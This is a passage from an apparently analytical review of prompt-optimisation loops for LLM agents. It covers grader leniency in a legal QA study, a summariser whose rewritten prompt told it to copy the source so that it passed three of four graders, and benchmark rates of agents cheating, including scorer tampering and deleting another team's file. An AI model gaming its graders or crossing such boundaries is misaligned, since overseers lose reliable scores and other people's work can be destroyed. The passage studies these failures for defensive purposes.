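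The total of 13 probably overstates how many bad changes the safeguards stopped. The two patches with too many examples had followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one. The placeholder incident appears to be the one that a person had to catch in the prototype.

PROCTOR may also have a mild form of the problem that Pan and colleagues found. If the Teacher rejects a patch, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections. As Wahi acknowledges, the patch that finally passes may be better, or the Optimizer may just have learned what this Teacher accepts.

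All the pass rates come from single runs. Most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases, every model came from one family, and other researchers can't rerun the private system. Because of these limits, Wahi's report can't show how common these failures are, though it is good evidence that they happen in real use. The report also doesn't compare PROCTOR with a simpler loop, so the value of each safeguard is a matter of judgement.

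### Lenient and strict graders

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, found that feedback from a lenient grader produced better prompts than feedback from a strict one. They had four models answer open-ended questions from Swiss law exams, with Qwen3-32B as the lenient grader and DeepSeek-V3 as the strict one. For each answering model, they ran one prompt search with each grader's feedback, using 60 questions to find faults and 240 to choose between prompts. Both graders then scored the resulting answers to 2,541 other questions.

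The table gives the gain over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Answering model | Strict grader's score, after strict feedback | Strict grader's score, after lenient feedback | Lenient grader's score, after strict feedback | Lenient grader's score, after lenient feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.4 | +7.2 | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +4.2 |
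| gpt-oss-120b | +4.7 | +3.9 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.0 | +12.1 | +5.8 | +6.7 |

Prompts produced with lenient feedback did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Even the strict grader rated these prompts higher for three of the four models.

The prompts suggest why. The strict grader's feedback was mostly about things an answer should not have said, so the rewriting model added prohibitions, many of them tied to particular cases. One prompt ended up with instructions about how to tax a specific kind of partnership. The lenient grader's feedback was mostly about what was missing, and it led to general methods, such as working out what kind of question it is and then choosing a structure to suit it. Such methods can also help with a question about inheritance, where a rule about partnerships is useless.

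Combining graders didn't solve the problem. A search that used the lowest score from a group of graders gained only 0.8 points on that combined score, and the resulting prompt scored 0.8 points lower than the original under the strict grader. The graders had objected to opposite faults, and their comments called for conflicting changes to the prompt.

Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimising with a lenient grader. But they used only one lenient grader and one strict one, so the effect of leniency can't be separated from that of other differences between the two models. Two of the four answering models were also from the lenient grader's family, and one of those was the same model as the grader.

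It is also unclear whether the answers got better. The researchers reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. But those ten were the most likely to look good, and all of the improved answers were longer, which both graders may have favoured. A developer who follows the recommendation should therefore use the lenient grader only for its comments and use a separate, stricter gate to accept or reject revisions, because a lenient gate would let bad ones through.

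### A summariser that learned to copy

A tutorial from OpenAI and the consulting firm Bain shows how a loop can satisfy its graders and lose sight of the task. In *Self-Evolving Agents*, Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025) build a deliberately simple agent that summarises sections of a drug company's regulatory documents. Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

- A program checks what share of the section's chemical names appear in the summary, spelled exactly the same way.
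- Another program checks how close the summary is to 100 words.
- A similarity measure compares the summary with the original section.
- GPT-4.1 judges whether the summary preserves the important facts.

A summary passes if at least three of the four graders pass it, or if its average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, another model rewrites the prompt and the agent tries again.

The loop began with a two-sentence prompt asking for a summary. After five sections, the prompt told the agent not to paraphrase or summarise anything and to preserve every detail in its original order, which amounted to telling it to copy the text.

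The scoring rule makes this a sensible strategy. A word-for-word copy contains every chemical name, is identical to the source and leaves out no facts, so it should get full marks from three graders. The length score falls to zero at 220 words. A copy of any longer section would therefore average

(1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75,

and it would pass, because three graders are enough. The last section in the published log passed with an average of exactly 0.750. The log doesn't give the four separate scores, so this may be a coincidence, but it is what copying would produce.

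The log doesn't show that the revisions improved the prompt. The original prompt averaged 0.805 on the one section it was tried on, and failed. Two revisions later, a prompt that averaged 0.762 on the same section passed because it satisfied three graders. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three other sections. The loop would have had to run the original and final prompts on the same sections to find out which was better.

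Kwatra and colleagues acknowledge that this loop risked overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback, and they recommend human approval of new prompts in real use. They also tried GEPA with the same graders, and it produced a much more sensible prompt, which asks for a single paragraph of 45 to 70 words. They say this prompt was validated on separate data, but in the published code the validation set is the first tenth of the training set.

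A developer could fix the copying by failing any summary that is too long, regardless of its other scores. The answer gate in Lumer and colleagues' reward works this way.

### How readily the underlying model cheats

The models in a loop also differ in how often they take shortcuts. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

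| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer should check the exact model rather than rely on the company's reputation.

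These rates are a reasonable guide when choosing a model to run the synthesis agent, since an agent that cheats will produce misleading scores for any prompt. They are less useful for choosing the model that rewrites the prompts. The keyword preamble in Wahi's report involved no tampering, and a rewriting model might add one in good faith when following the grader's requests for those words. Rates can also rise when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents often copied a teammate's cheat even when a shared record labelled it as rejected.

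### Why some gains carried over

Lumer and colleagues' gains carried over to new topics, while the keyword preamble and the copying prompt raised scores without improving the work, probably because of differences in the feedback. A rewriting model tries to generate an instruction that would have prevented the faults it was shown. If the comment is that a page doesn't support a figure, the obvious instruction is to check the page before citing it, which is good advice on any topic. But the obvious fix for an explanation marked down for lacking expected terms is an instruction to add them.

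The experiment that replaced the comments with a single number is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because it kept the agent, tasks and optimiser the same. The legal study also supports it, since comments about particular cases led to rules about particular cases. Wahi's and OpenAI's examples fit the explanation too, but neither was set up to test it.

It also matters how easily an agent can satisfy a check without doing the work. Adding keywords or copying a page takes almost no effort, but to pass all of Lumer and colleagues' checks, an agent has to give the right answer and cite a page that exists and appears to support the claim. An agent could still exploit the last check, because the grader sometimes accepted pages that were only on a related topic. The search produced only six revisions, and a longer search might have produced some that exploited this. The gain on new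 topics therefore doesn't show that the same grader would be safe in a loop that runs every week for a year.

Before accepting a new instruction, a developer can use the same check as Wahi's Teacher: would the rule still be right if someone replaced every test case? "Open the full text of any study the report relies on" clearly passes, while a list of answers to training questions clearly fails. An instruction to distrust trials with fewer than 100 pupils is harder to judge. It belongs in the prompt if it comes from published guidance on reviewing evidence, but probably doesn't if the rewriting model added it because three failed questions happened to involve small trials. Since the wording is the same in both cases, the developer has to find out where the rule came from, and then test it on topics the loop has not used.
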